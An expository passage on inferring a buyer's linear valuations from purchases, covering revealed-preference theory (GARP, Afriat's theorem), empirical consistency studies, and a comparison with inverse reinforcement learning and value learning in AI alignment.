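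On days when the buyer does worse, Cai and colleagues add the shortfall to a corruption total $C$, and they prove regret of order $n + C$. This bound is better than the previous one if her mistakes eventually stop, but worse if small mistakes continue forever, because $C$ then grows in proportion to $T$. The bounds differ partly because only Sakaue and colleagues let days when the recommendation is better than her basket offset other days.

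The observer also has to know an upper limit on $C$ beforehand. The steps in this method shrink so quickly that the guess can move only a limited distance in total. If early mistakes push the guess too far from the true values, it can't get back, and the observer may keep losing value every day even if the buyer never errs again. Halving the step sizes is enough to protect against a $C$ of order $n$.

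Oki and Sakaue don't need such a limit, but their method works only under M-convexity, where just the order of the values matters. From each purchase the observer draws arrows from more valuable to less valuable goods. If the arrows form a cycle, at least one purchase since the last restart must have been a mistake, so the observer erases all the arrows and starts again. (This assumes that no two goods have the same value, because a tie could also produce a cycle.)

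Each restart requires at least one new mistaken purchase, so $C$ mistakes cause at most $C$ restarts, and the regret is of order $(C+1)\,n\log n$. For ten goods, three mistaken purchases raise the upper bound on wrong predictions from 32 to 131. A mistake that never leads to a cycle does no lasting harm, because the observer can still find an order that fits all the arrows.

### Buyers who care what they disclose

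A buyer may also depart from her tastes on purpose. Suppose A is a medicine she values at 8 per unit, but the embarrassment of being seen buying it offsets 3 of that. She then behaves exactly like a linear buyer who values A at 5. The observer predicts her purchases correctly but underestimates what the medicine is worth to her.

Prediction becomes much harder if her discomfort depends on what she turned down. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) studies this case. The buyer knows that choosing basket $x$ reveals that she prefers it to every other basket she could have had, and she cares about both the basket and what her choice reveals. The paper proves that any record of choices is consistent with such a buyer, even if she always prefers to reveal less.

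One might hope to rule this out by assuming separable utility, which here means that her ranking of the baskets themselves doesn't depend on what she discloses. Cummings and colleagues show that this assumption doesn't help. We can see why in a shop with a finite number of baskets. Let $M$ be the set of baskets she can afford on some day, let $D$ be the list of comparisons her choice discloses, and suppose she maximises

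$$w(x) - f(D),$$

where $w(x)$ is the worth of the basket and $f(D)$ is the cost of the disclosure. Choose any $w$ at all. Let $f$ charge a large amount $K$ for each comparison on the list, with a discount for exactly those lists that appear in the record. The discount is smaller than $K$ but larger than any difference in worth between two baskets.

Whichever basket she picks from $M$, she discloses the same number of comparisons, one for each basket she leaves. The charges are therefore equal, and the discount makes the recorded choice the best one. Disclosing an extra comparison is always worse for her, because $K$ exceeds the discount. So the same purchases fit values of 8, 6 and 3, values of 3, 6 and 8, or any others.

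Nobody would expect a real shopper to have this contrived disclosure cost, but the observer can't exclude it from the purchases alone and needs a further assumption. Cummings and colleagues propose assuming that the cost of a disclosure is the sum of separate costs for the comparisons in it, which does have testable consequences.

Suppose a buyer chooses $x$ when only $x$ and $y$ are available, but switches to $y$ when $z$ is added. An ordinary buyer would never do this, but a privacy-aware buyer might, because preferring $x$ to $z$ could be more embarrassing than preferring $y$ to $z$. Suppose $x$ leads $y$ by 2 at first, adding $z$ changes the lead by $-3$, and adding a fourth basket $u$ instead changes it by $-4$. In the additive model, adding both $z$ and $u$ changes the lead by $-7$, so $y$ is ahead by 5. More generally, if adding either basket alone makes her switch from $x$ to $y$,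 adding both can't make her choose $x$. If she did choose $x$ from all four, that would refute the additive model, whatever her tastes and whatever she wanted to hide.

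## Comparison with revealed-preference theory

When no linear valuation fits a record of purchases, another utility function still might. Economists have studied which records a utility function can fit since Samuelson's 1938 paper, which proposed what is now called the weak axiom: a buyer's purchases should never show both that she prefers basket $x$ to basket $y$ and that she prefers $y$ to $x$. Samuelson left open whether a utility function fits every record that meets this condition. One does when there are only two goods, but with three or more, a buyer can satisfy the weak axiom and still prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Houthakker ruled out such cycles in 1950 with the strong axiom. Most economists now use a slightly weaker condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

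### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Let $x_t$ be the basket the buyer chose on day $t$, when the prices were $p_t$. It is directly revealed preferred to another day's basket $x_s$ if she could have had $x_s$ for what she spent:

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t.$$

The preference is strict if $x_s$ would have cost less, because she could then have bought $x_s$ and something more. A basket is indirectly revealed preferred to another if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. GARP requires that if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or indirectly, then $x_s$ is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to $x_t$.

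The table applies this to the earlier purchases from Monday to Wednesday and to the Thursday when the buyer spent 4 on one unit of A. Each row lists the cost of each of the four baskets at one day's prices, so the diagonal shows what she actually spent each day.

| Prices on | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Wednesday's basket | Thursday's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4 |
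| Tuesday | 5.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 4.25 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Thursday | 5 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 4 |

On Monday she could have afforded Wednesday's basket, and on each of the first three days she could have afforded Thursday's. She could not have afforded an earlier day's basket on any later day, so there is no cycle and the record satisfies GARP, even though no linear valuation fits both Wednesday and Thursday.

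A buyer who always chose the more expensive good would violate GARP. Suppose A costs 2 and B costs 1 on the first day, and the prices are swapped on the second. She spends 1 each day, buying half a unit of A on the first day and half a unit of B on the second. On each day the other basket would have cost only 0.5, so each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right condition for a finite record. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, states the theorem as an equivalence, which includes these three claims:

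1. Some utility function that always increases with the quantity of each good makes every observed basket a best choice.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $U_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$, one of each per purchase, such that for every pair of days

$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

We can read $U_t$ as the value of day $t$'s basket and $\lambda_t$ as the value of an extra unit of money that day. If the basket $x_s$ would have cost one unit of money more than the buyer spent on day $t$, it can be worth at most $\lambda_t$ more than the basket she bought that day.

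These numbers give a utility function directly:

$$\hat u(x) = \min_t \big\{\, U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \,\big\}.$$

Each purchase gives one linear function, and $\hat u$ is their minimum at every point. The inequalities ensure that $\hat u(x_t) = U_t$. Any basket $x$ that cost no more than $x_t$ on day $t$ has $p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \le 0$, so $\hat u(x) \le U_t$. The observed basket $x_t$ is therefore a best choice under $\hat u$.

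The hard part of the theorem is showing that the numbers exist when GARP holds. Krishnamurthy gives a short proof for records in which no basket would have cost exactly what the buyer spent on another day. If there are no cycles, then on some day she could afford none of the other baskets. Krishnamurthy sets that day aside, finds numbers for the rest, and then adds it back with $U$ low enough to satisfy the other days' inequalities and $\lambda$ high enough to satisfy its own.

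Consider a buyer who always spends half her budget on A and half on B. With a budget of 1, she buys $(0.5, 0.5)$ at prices $(1, 1)$ and $(0.25, 0.5)$ at prices $(2, 1)$. The second basket would have cost 0.75 on the first day, and the first would have cost 1.5 on the second day, so her purchases satisfy GARP. We set the second day aside and start with $U_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$. The first day's inequality then limits $U_2$ to 0.75. If we choose 0.75, $\lambda_2$ must be at least 0.5, and we can choose 1. The result is

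$$\hat u(x) = \min\{\, x_A + x_B,\;\; 2x_A + x_B - 0.25 \,\}.$$

Under this function, A is worth twice as much per unit as B until she has a quarter of a unit of A, and the same as B after that.

### Adapting the theorem to the one-unit limit

In Afriat's theorem, the buyer can buy any quantity she can afford, and she always spends her whole budget. The one-unit limit restricts how much our buyer can buy and may leave her with money unspent, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to her.

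Krishnamurthy describes an extension by Forges and Minelli (2009) that covers other budget sets, and shows how to combine several limits into one. For our buyer, the combined limit is $g_t(x) \le 0$, where

$$g_t(x) = \max\{\, p_t \cdot x - B_t,\; x_1 - 1,\; \dots,\; x_n - 1 \,\}.$$

But this version treats a preference as strict only if the rejected basket has $g_t < 0$, meaning the basket contains no good in full. Most of our buyer's baskets contain at least one good in full, so the observer would miss most contradictions.

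If the buyer always wants more of any good she hasn't bought a full unit of, the original inequalities still work and only the argument needs adapting. A basket that costs less than the one she bought must contain less than a full unit of some good. She could have added a little of that good without exceeding the budget or the one-unit limit, so the preference is still strict. Conversely, Afriat's function makes her basket the best of all those that cost no more, including those within the limit. If she bought everything in the shop, no available basket could be better.

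The limit has a larger effect on the test for linearity. Without it, Monday's purchase of both A and B would show that a unit of A is worth exactly 2 units of B to her, and Wednesday's would show that it is worth exactly 1.5. But she may have bought some A only because she had already bought all the B the limit allowed.

### Linearity as a stricter test

A linear buyer who spends her whole budget automatically satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The earlier proof that buying down the list is best showed that, for any other basket $y$ within the one-unit limit,

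$$v \cdot y \le v \cdot x_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (y - x_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the marginal good's value per unit of money. This is Afriat's inequality with $U_t = v \cdot x_t$. The difference is that Afriat's theorem allows a new linear function for each purchase, while a linear buyer must have the same $v$ every day.

The buyer who splits her money equally can't meet this requirement. Her two purchases fail the partial-purchase test, because a unit of A would have to be worth 1 unit of B on the first day and 2 on the second. By contrast, no finite record can show that a buyer's utility isn't concave, because if any increasing utility function fits the record, Afriat's concave one does too.

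A GARP violation is a cycle of baskets, while a violation of the cycle test for linearity is a cycle of goods. According to Krishnamurthy, checking GARP takes on the order of $T^3$ steps for $T$ purchases. Once the observer has collected the ratio bounds, the linearity test takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ goods. With ten goods and a thousand purchases, the linearity test takes about a thousand steps and the GARP check about a billion.

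Many assumptions lie between these two extremes. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys types of utility function testable with a modified version of GARP.

### Why an explanation is not a forecast

The function we built for the equal splitter fits her first purchase but does not predict it, because at prices $(1, 1)$ it gives a worth of 1 both to her basket and to every other way of spending the budget that includes at least a quarter of a unit of A.

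The function can also gain a linear piece with every purchase, while a linear valuation never gets longer.

Instead of picking one utility function, the observer can predict the set of all baskets that would satisfy GARP together with the record. Sometimes this works well. Suppose a buyer spends 1 on a whole unit of A when A and B both cost 1. The next day A still costs 1, B costs 2, and her budget is again 1. If she bought any B, she would be passing over a unit of A that she could still afford for a basket that cost less than A the day before. GARP rules this out, so she must buy a unit of A.

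But if she has only 0.5 to spend, she can't afford a whole unit of A, and we can't predict what she will buy from the first purchase alone. She could buy half a unit of A, a quarter of a unit of B or any mixture that costs the same. If we assume her valuations are linear, we can still predict half a unit of A, because her ranking of the goods doesn't depend on her budget.

Beigman and Vohra's result that buyers in general can't be predicted depends on fat-shattering dimension, a measure of how varied the buyers' behaviour can be. Zadimoghaddam and Roth report that this dimension is infinite for the class of all increasing utility functions. Roughly, this means that for some fixed margin there is no limit to the number of days on which buyers with such utilities could produce every combination of high and low purchases.

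For example, suppose A and B always cost 1, and the budget comes from a list of a million amounts between 0.5 and 1. For each amount, a coin toss decides whether the buyer spends it all on A or all on B. Her basket at a higher budget is always revealed preferred to her basket at a lower one, and never the reverse. Her purchases therefore satisfy GARP however the coin lands, and by Afriat's theorem some concave utility function fits them. An observer who has seen her spend 0.70 and 0.72 can only guess whether she will spend 0.71 on A or on B. The same problem arises however many purchases the observer sees, because the list of budgets can be made longer.

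A linear buyer at equal prices would always start with the same good, so a single purchase would settle the matter.

Another way to exclude the coin-tossing buyer is to limit how sharply purchases can change. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, assume that a small change in prices and budget changes the basket by at most $L$ times as much. The number of purchases that is enough to learn her demand function to within an average distance of $\varepsilon$ is then of order

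$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\Big(\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{n+1}\ln^2\frac1\varepsilon + \ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

With ten goods, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this bound by about 8,000, even ignoring the logarithms. For a linear buyer, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of purchases needed, though the two measures of error differ. The linear buyer is easier to learn because so few numbers describe her. Her demand isn't smooth in this sense, because her basket jumps when a price ratio crosses a value ratio.

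### What linearity risks

If the buyer's valuations aren't linear, the predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose an observer of the equal splitter estimates, as a compromise, that she values one unit of A at 1.5 units of B. The observer then predicts that she will buy one unit of A and no B at prices $(1, 1)$, and one unit of B and no A at $(2, 1)$. She actually buys some of both each day, so relying on these predictions would leave the franchise owner without one of the goods she buys.

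The two tests can help the observer decide what to do about a bad fit. If the purchases fail the linear test but satisfy GARP, another form of utility function may fit them. If they violate GARP, changing the form can't help. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, describe two ways to interpret a violation: the buyer may have failed to choose the best basket, or her tastes may have changed between purchases. The observer can't tell which happened from the purchases alone.

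### How easy GARP is to satisfy

Satisfying GARP is weak evidence if almost any purchases would do so. For example, a buyer who splits a budget of 1 at random between two goods, once at prices $(2, 1)$ and once at $(1, 2)$, violates GARP only one time in nine. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) addresses this with Selten's measure of predictive success, which accounts for how much of the possible behaviour a theory allows.

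Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that the problem gets worse as the number of goods grows. For a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially with the number of goods, provided relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying. Every cycle includes at least one comparison in which the buyer could afford another day's basket even though prices, relative to her budget, were higher on average across goods than on that other day. That basket must therefore have consisted mainly of goods that were unusually cheap on the day of the comparison. This easily happens by chance with two goods but almost never with fifty, because random spending averages out over the goods.

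The effect is already large with a moderate number of goods. Crawford and Tian simulated buyers who spent at random, facing prices as dispersed as those paid by 2,100 households in Denver. With ten purchases of nine goods, more than 90% of these buyers satisfied GARP. Even with 50 purchases, the share reached 95% by the time there were 20 goods.

Stricter assumptions make the test more informative. With 24 goods and ten purchases, 99.96% of random buyers satisfied GARP. When Crawford and Tian also required utility to be a sum of separate functions for six groups of four goods, only 0.5% passed. Linearity is an even stricter assumption. A buyer who spreads her money at random over all the goods buys some of each. If she never reaches the one-unit limit, she fails the linear test as soon as relative prices change.

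These shares describe buyers who spend at random on everything, which real shoppers don't do. Gauthier and colleagues instead compare with buyers whose demand is smooth but may not maximise any utility function. They prove that once a record is long enough to learn any such demand function to within $\varepsilon$, a buyer more than $\varepsilon$ from every utility maximiser in the class violates GARP with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Under this assumption, a record long enough to make the test reliable is also long enough to predict from.

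### What real purchases show

Few people satisfy GARP exactly over a long record, so economists also measure how close they come. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index. For a given fraction $e$, a purchased basket counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most $e$ times what the buyer spent. The index is the highest $e$ at which no violations remain. It is 0.5 for the buyer who always chose the more expensive good.

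*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the choices that 1,055 people made in an experiment and in a supermarket. In the experiment, each person made 22 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The supermarket data cover their monthly purchases of meat and vegetables over two years.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
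|---|---|---|
| People with no GARP violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People clearly more consistent than random shuffles of their own choices | 77% | 23% |

The averages are almost the same, but the last row shows that they mean different things. For most supermarket shoppers, randomly reassigning their spending shares to different months often gave a record about as consistent as the real one. A high index in such data may reflect the prices more than the shopper.

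People who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket. Even within the supermarket, the correlations in consistency between different foods or different years were below 0.2. An observer therefore can't assume that someone whose choices fit a utility function well in one setting will make choices that fit one well in another.

Crawford and Pless obtained a much lower index from more detailed data. They used the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households in 2015, recorded by barcode, and found an average of 0.51. Two earlier studies that combined purchases by month had found 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to the length of the record, since their households each shopped on about 129 days, while the earlier studies had about 25 monthly observations. They interpret the result as households wasting nearly half their budget.

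That interpretation is too strong. A household's index depends only on the worst cycle in its record, so it doesn't measure average waste, and further purchases can lower it but never raise it. Households bought so few of the available products on any one day that about 98% of the prices were missing. Crawford and Pless filled these in with random draws from the prices observed for the same product, which could create violations in the record of a perfectly consistent household.

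GARP can improve forecasts even for buyers who violate it. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets at 50 sets of prices. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP over all 50 choices, so at most 20 could have had exactly linear utility.

Aguiar and Kashaev forecast these choices with Chronos-2, Amazon's general-purpose model for predicting time series. They first trained it further on purchases by 40,000 artificial buyers. To create each buyer, they drew random baskets and kept only those that satisfied GARP together with her earlier ones. They then gave the model each real person's first 35 choices, and it predicted the next ones from the new prices. The extra training reduced the average distance between predicted and actual baskets by 31% for the next choice, and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15.

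Over ten choices, the forecasts improved for 121 of the 154 people and got worse for the other 33. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from GARP itself, because Aguiar and Kashaev did not report training the model on artificial buyers who kept to a budget but violated GARP. The model might also have learned from such buyers that people buy less of a good when its price rises.

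## Comparison with learning values from choices

An observer who forecasts purchases needs the buyer's values only to make good predictions, whereas value learning, a branch of AI alignment research, aims to learn the values themselves. An AI system infers what a person wants from what she does, then acts on it for her. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching version, in which the system learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises it. The reason for learning the function is that people are unlikely to write down a good objective by hand, and even small errors in one can lead to bad results.

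The main method is inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that gets the most of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the problem to Kalman in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and Ng and Russell gave one of the first treatments in machine learning in 2000.

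Alignment research also borrows from economics the assumption that one can infer a person's goals from her behaviour. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers, chosen mainly by citation count from those that cite four influential works. Most of these papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they don't define. Smart and colleagues trace this use of preferences to revealed-preference theory, and in particular to that assumption.

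### The buyer as a one-step case

Inverse reinforcement learning usually models a person's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The process consists of the states she can be in, the actions she can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for each step she waits for it. Her policy assigns an action to each state.

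| The buyer's problem | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Values per unit | Weights in the reward function |
| Prices and budget | Environment |
| Basket | Action |
| Demand function | Policy |

The first row applies when the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features. For the buyer, the features are the quantities in her basket. Her problem is a special case because today's basket doesn't affect tomorrow's prices or budget.

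As with the buyer's values, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves it unchanged. This is like paying the buyer 10 for every visit, whatever she buys, whereas adding 10 to the value of each good changed how she ranked them.

### Separating today's reward from tomorrow's

The choices of a person who plans ahead are ambiguous in a way the buyer's aren't. Suppose a shopper chooses each morning between bread and flour, and choosing flour gives her an extra loaf the next day. If she usually picks flour, the observer can't tell whether she enjoys buying it for its own sake or wants the extra loaf.

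Cao and colleagues study people who choose at random but favour better actions. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is its total value, including discounted future rewards, and $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are. With $\lambda = 1$, a shopper who picks flour 73% of the time shows that flour leads bread by 1. If $r$ is flour's lead in immediate reward, $c$ is the reward from the extra loaf and $\gamma = 0.5$, then

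$$r + 0.5c = 1.$$

This fits a shopper who only likes buying flour ($r = 1$, $c = 0$), one who only wants the loaf ($r = 0$, $c = 2$), and everyone in between. If a more patient shopper with the same rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$ picks flour 86% of the time, a lead of 1.8, then $r + 0.9c = 1.8$. Together, the two equations give $r = 0$ and $c = 2$.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The ten missing numbers are the values of being in each state, and any choice of them gives a reward function that fits the policy. Observing a policy for the same rewards under a second discount rate, or a second set of probabilities for the next state, determines the rewards up to an added constant, provided the two environments differ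 enough in how actions affect the future. Varying the environment therefore helps identify the rewards, just as varying relative prices helps identify the buyer's valuations.

Cao and colleagues need only two environments, while the buyer's observer needs many price lists. One reason is that Cao and colleagues start from the complete policy, with the exact probability of every action, which an observer would need a long record to estimate. The policy's randomness also helps because it shows how strongly a person prefers one action to another, whereas a linear buyer who never errs buys the better good whether it is better by a lot or a little.

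The observer can infer the scale of the rewards from the randomness only because they know $\lambda$. A person whose rewards and $\lambda$ were both ten times as large would behave identically. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work on people who choose without this randomness used several environments and recovered rewards only up to a scale and a constant.

*Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) introduces PEARL, an algorithm that combines revealed-preference theory with inverse reinforcement learning to find the utility function that best explains a consumer's purchases. The utility function is a neural network that is concave in the quantities bought. PEARL did better than a benchmark method on synthetic data, with and without noise, but these tests can't show how well it would describe real shoppers.

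### When the observer misreads the options

In the buyer model, the observer knows what she could have bought. Records of human behaviour seldom include this.

Suppose all three goods cost 1, the buyer has 1 to spend, and A is out of stock. She buys a unit of B. An observer who doesn't know A is out of stock infers that B is worth at least as much as A. Her purchases from Monday to Wednesday had shown that a unit of A is worth between 1 and 1.5 units of B, so the observer concludes that the two are worth exactly the same. In fact, a unit of A is worth about 1.33 units of B. A linear valuation still fits the whole record, so the cycle test doesn't detect the error. If A and B are both too expensive to buy in full, the observer will wrongly predict that she chooses B over A whenever A costs between 1 and 1.33 times as much as B.

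An observer who knows the stock can avoid this by replacing the condition $x_j < 1$ in the inference rule with $x_j < q_j$, where $q_j$ is the amount of good $j$ on sale. If no A is on sale, the purchase then gives no bound on the buyer's valuation of A. But a buyer can also overlook a good that is on sale, which a stock list would not show.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing the only other pack in the supermarket. If a robot assumes she compared both, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

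Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm from such errors. A simulated person showed a robot the best route she could find across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred how much she disliked lava and delay. The robot was sometimes wrong about which routes she had to choose from. For every type of error, the median loss was zero, because the error usually didn't change the robot's estimates enough to alter its own route. The average loss was highest when the robot left out some routes she had and included some she didn't, and the best route was among those it wrongly included.

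In a separate test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal was better. The robot interpreted her long route through lava as a deliberate choice. It scored 0.67 lower than a robot that knew her options, on a scale where reaching the goal earned 2.

At worst, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. If A and B were both out of stock, our buyer would spend her money on C, and the observer would conclude that C, the good she values least, was her favourite.

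Freedman and colleagues prove that a robot's errors about which set of options a person had cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either set, and the robot must be as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the reverse. The first condition fails when the shop doesn't stock the buyer's favourite, A, because the buyer would have chosen A if it had been available.

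The observer can also be wrong about her beliefs. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies would make it more likely that he mistook the can for tuna. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a harder case, in which Alice calls a bet. The call makes sense if she thinks her hand is better than her opponent's and wants to win money, or if she thinks it is worse and wants to lose money.

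### Values and a flawed planner

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the most general form of the problem of learning values from choices. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$ and wants to recover $R$.

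For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The purchases of our buyer, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

- She values the goods at 8, 6 and 3 and always picks the best basket.
- She values them at $-8$, $-6$ and $-3$ and always picks the worst basket.
- She values nothing and buys these baskets out of habit.
- On each visit she values only the exact basket she buys, so she can never make a mistake.

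More purchases don't resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the buyer would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an assistant does for the buyer, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, reversing the signs of both the values and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program, so the first two descriptions are about equally simple. The habit and the perfect fit are close to the simplest descriptions possible. Armstrong explained in a talk that the simplest explanations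 of human behaviour tend to be ones in which people are fully rational and always make the best decision available.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible description is longer because it must separate a person's tastes from her errors. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible description would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim is a conjecture with informal support, unlike the result about reversed signs.

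One can object that human behaviour may have no shorter explanation than the sensible one. People's choices do come from goals and imperfect planning, and any program that reproduces the choices must reproduce the biased ones too. If so, preferring simpler explanations would rule out the habit and perfect-fit explanations, but it would still barely favour the true values over their negatives, since the two descriptions differ by only a few symbols.

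A second objection is that one can also reverse two parts of any theory in physics so that the changes cancel, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* replies that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use. The choice of description does matter for an assistant, which would fill our buyer's basket under one and leave it empty under the other. It doesn't matter for the franchise owner, who should order the same stock either way.

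Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about values or planning that observations alone can't supply. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. A mild one would be that people generally do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the buyer who always picks the worst basket. The buyer model makes the much stronger assumption that the buyer plans perfectly. Under that assumption, her purchases bound the ratios between her values, but no purchase can confirm the assumption.

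### A rational buyer who is unsure of her values

Perfect planning doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Suppose A is a remedy that works for half of all people. One buyer values a unit at 12 if it works for her and 4 if it doesn't, and she doesn't know whether it does. A second buyer likes the taste and values it at 8 whether or not it works. Both value B at 6. Since the first buyer's expected value for A is also 8, the two make the same purchases at any prices.

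Suppose an assistant learns that the remedy doesn't work for either buyer. If A and B both cost 1 and each buyer has 1 to spend, the assistant should switch the first buyer to B and keep buying A for the second, but it can't tell from their past purchases which buyer is which.

The two buyers would respond differently to an offer to test whether A works. Knowing the result before shopping would raise the expected worth of the first buyer's basket from 8 to 9, since she would buy A if it worked and B if it didn't. The second buyer would gain nothing. An assistant that can talk to the buyer can tell her the result and see what she does. So the ambiguity lasts only until she has a chance to learn more about her own values, but a shop's records may not include such a chance.

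### Using the ratios to act for her

Suppose we set these doubts aside and give an assistant the exact ratios between the buyer's values. For goods she already knows, it can then spend her budget as well as she could, because the ratios determine her best basket at any prices.

The ratios aren't enough when the assistant has to weigh the buyer's gains against someone else's. Suppose the shop has one unit of A and one of B left, and the assistant must give one to our buyer, who values A at 8 and B at 6, and the other to a second buyer, for whom a unit of A is worth 2 units of B. If the second buyer's values are 2 and 1, the total is higher when our buyer gets A (9 against 8). If they are 20 and 10, the total is higher when the second buyer gets A (26 against 18). The second buyer's purchases are the same in both cases.

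Armstrong and Mindermann call the unknown scale unproblematic because it doesn't affect the order of a person's preferences. That is true for one person, but an assistant that serves two people needs a common scale to weigh their values against each other. Making each person's values sum to 1 would set a common scale, but it would be a decision about how much each person counts, and their purchases provide no evidence for it.

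The ratios also give no information about goods the buyer has never faced. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never made a choice that shows it. Statistics from other people can help with familiar things such as music, but not with unprecedented events.

His solution uses the fact that people value many things because of what they lead to. Suppose Miriam believes that a vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, and avoiding flu is worth 100 to her. The vaccine is then worth $0.15 \times 100 = 15$. An observer who knows this can predict that a mask that cuts the risk from 20% to 14% would be worth 6 to her, even if she has never seen one. A utility function that lists only the 15 doesn't allow this prediction, because it leaves out the reason she values the vaccine.

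The method depends on knowing what she believes. If she thought the vaccine cut her risk of flu by 30 percentage points, the same value of 15 for the vaccine would mean she valued avoiding flu at only 50.

Even a correct prediction may be a poor guide to what an assistant should do. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because he wrongly believes it has almost no effect on his health. His purchases would show that he values cigarettes highly, so an assistant that relied on his purchases would keep buying cigarettes for him. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the assistant should follow what the smoker wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts.

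*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that some human values are incommensurable, meaning that no rate of exchange exists between them. A person might buy both medicine for a parent and books for a child without valuing the two in any fixed ratio. Bounds on such a ratio would then describe her past spending but not a value she holds.

### Past choices against written instructions

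A user can also tell an assistant what she wants, so it doesn't have to rely on her purchases. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI predicts people's choices better from their earlier choices or from their written instructions. They asked 267 US adults to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices of a similar kind. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's instructions, and asked both to predict the new choices.

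| What the predictor had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by an AI from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard model of risk-taking, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is small but statistically clear. The size of the effect is better judged against the baseline of 65%, because many of the choices were predictable without knowing anything about the person. Compared with that baseline, the 13 choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6.

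Two well-chosen choices were enough to match the instructions. This is plausible because the standard model, which did as well as the AI, describes a person's attitude to risk with a single number. By comparison, learning a buyer's valuations of ten goods requires finding nine ratios between the values of the goods.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. The AI-written instructions predicted about as well as the choices did, so text can contain the necessary information. People whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, were harder to predict by either method, but accuracy fell more with the written instructions.

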